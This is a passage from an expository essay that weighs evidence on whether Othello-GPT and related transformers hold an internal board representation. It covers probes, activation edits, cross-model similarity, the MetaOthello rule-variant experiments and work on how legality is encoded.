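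The 2025 paper casts doubt on whether a network uses its board representation in new tasks, but not on whether it has one. If a network groups boards by their legal moves, that could explain how it plays legally while confusing some boards. It doesn't explain why linear probes can read 99.6% of the squares from Othello-GPT's activations, or why editing those squares in the activations changes its moves.

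### Inside or outside?

Vafa and colleagues test behaviour because the inner workings of large models are hard to understand and may not reveal how a model will act on new data. They also note that a probe may find several different descriptions of the state in the same activations, without showing which one the model uses.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes Othello-GPT's legal play as given and asks whether the network achieves it by exploiting superficial statistics or by continuously maintaining a representation of the board. More tests of legal play alone would not answer that question, because a network that relied on enough shortcuts could also pass them.

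Each side correctly identifies a gap in the other's evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* sorts the Othello evidence into three levels: legal play, probes and edits. The edits connect the other two levels and address the objection that a probe can't show which description the model uses. But they test only the next move. The 2024 behavioural tests follow whole continuations, so they can reveal inconsistencies that a test of a single prediction would miss. Othello-GPT passed them, which counts in its favour.

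### Do similar networks share a board?

Yuan and Søgaard looked for evidence that didn't depend on probes. They aligned the internal representations of their seven language models with one another and found that the models had learned highly similar features. They argue that this supports the Othello world model hypothesis considerably more strongly than the earlier work did.

The seven models' similar representations don't establish that any of them worked out which discs flip, because all seven trained on the same kind of move lists. They could all have learned which squares players had used, how long ago, and which moves tend to follow one another, and those facts alone would make their representations alike.

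The models that Yuan and Søgaard aligned had trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, the models' top choices were illegal 24 to 38% of the time, so they can't have been using an accurate board very reliably. If they were still highly similar, high similarity doesn't require an accurate board. The comparison also lacks a baseline from untrained models, which would show how much similarity comes from the inputs alone.

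Shared move statistics could explain the similarity, so it is unclear how much this experiment adds. But they don't explain the original network's board representation, where linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" do much better than Garg's summary of the moves, which leaves out flips.

*MetaOthello* provides a better test because it changes the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained transformers on pairs of games, mixing standard Othello with one of three variants:

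- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in an outflanked line.
- In DelFlank, outflanked discs leave the board, and a player can move next to any disc of their own.
- Iago has the rules of Othello but a scrambled vocabulary, so each word stands for a different square.

The researchers trained linear board probes for each game in a pair and compared the probes' directions with a measure that is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Othello and NoMidFlip scored about 0.95 in early and late layers, and Othello and DelFlank about 0.67. Othello and Iago scored only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after they rotated one set of directions to fit the other. Random directions scored 0.68 after the same procedure.

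These similarities alone don't rule out shared move statistics as the explanation. Probes trained on similar labels tend to have similar weights, and most squares have the same state in Othello and NoMidFlip. Iago is the same game as Othello in different words, so a network that stored only a record of the moves might also store both versions in equivalent ways.

The edits are more convincing. The researchers used the directions from one game's probe to flip or erase discs in the other game, and the network's predictions followed the altered board nearly as well as with the game's own probe. This worked even between Othello and DelFlank, whose directions are only moderately similar and whose rules for legal moves differ. We would not expect this from shared move statistics, and it suggests that the network uses a common board representation and applies different rules to it.

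The network also has to determine which rules apply, because the same opening can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. *MetaOthello* traces this choice to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. After openings that fit both games, moves legal only in Othello received 48% of the probability on moves legal in just one game. Steering the circuit one way raised that share to 68%, and steering it the other way cut it to 1%.

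This is some evidence that these networks represent more than the board state, since they contain a signal for which rules are in force. It doesn't show that they store either set of rules in a compact form, and it may not apply to the original Othello-GPT, which had only one set of rules to learn.

### Does the network represent the rules?

Cao and colleagues studied this question in the original network. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves that outflank nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from each other.

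They then tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on examples. They measured how far the network's activations at one layer moved between consecutive turns, and compared the four steps starting at a given move with the four before it. After an illegal move, the steps tended to be shorter than usual for that stage of the game. Given one illegal and one legal move chosen at random, this measure identifies the illegal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on moves that outflank nothing, at 76%, and worst on moves to occupied squares, at 60%. The overall figure rose to about 75% when they used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations.

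The activations contain information about legality as well as the board. This is less surprising than finding the board, because training directly rewards the network for telling legal moves from illegal ones. A long list of pattern detectors would also separate legal from illegal moves, so these probes can't distinguish a general rule from a collection of local ones. The evidence is also correlational so far, as Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether pushing the activations towards a particular kind of violation would make the network break the corresponding rule.
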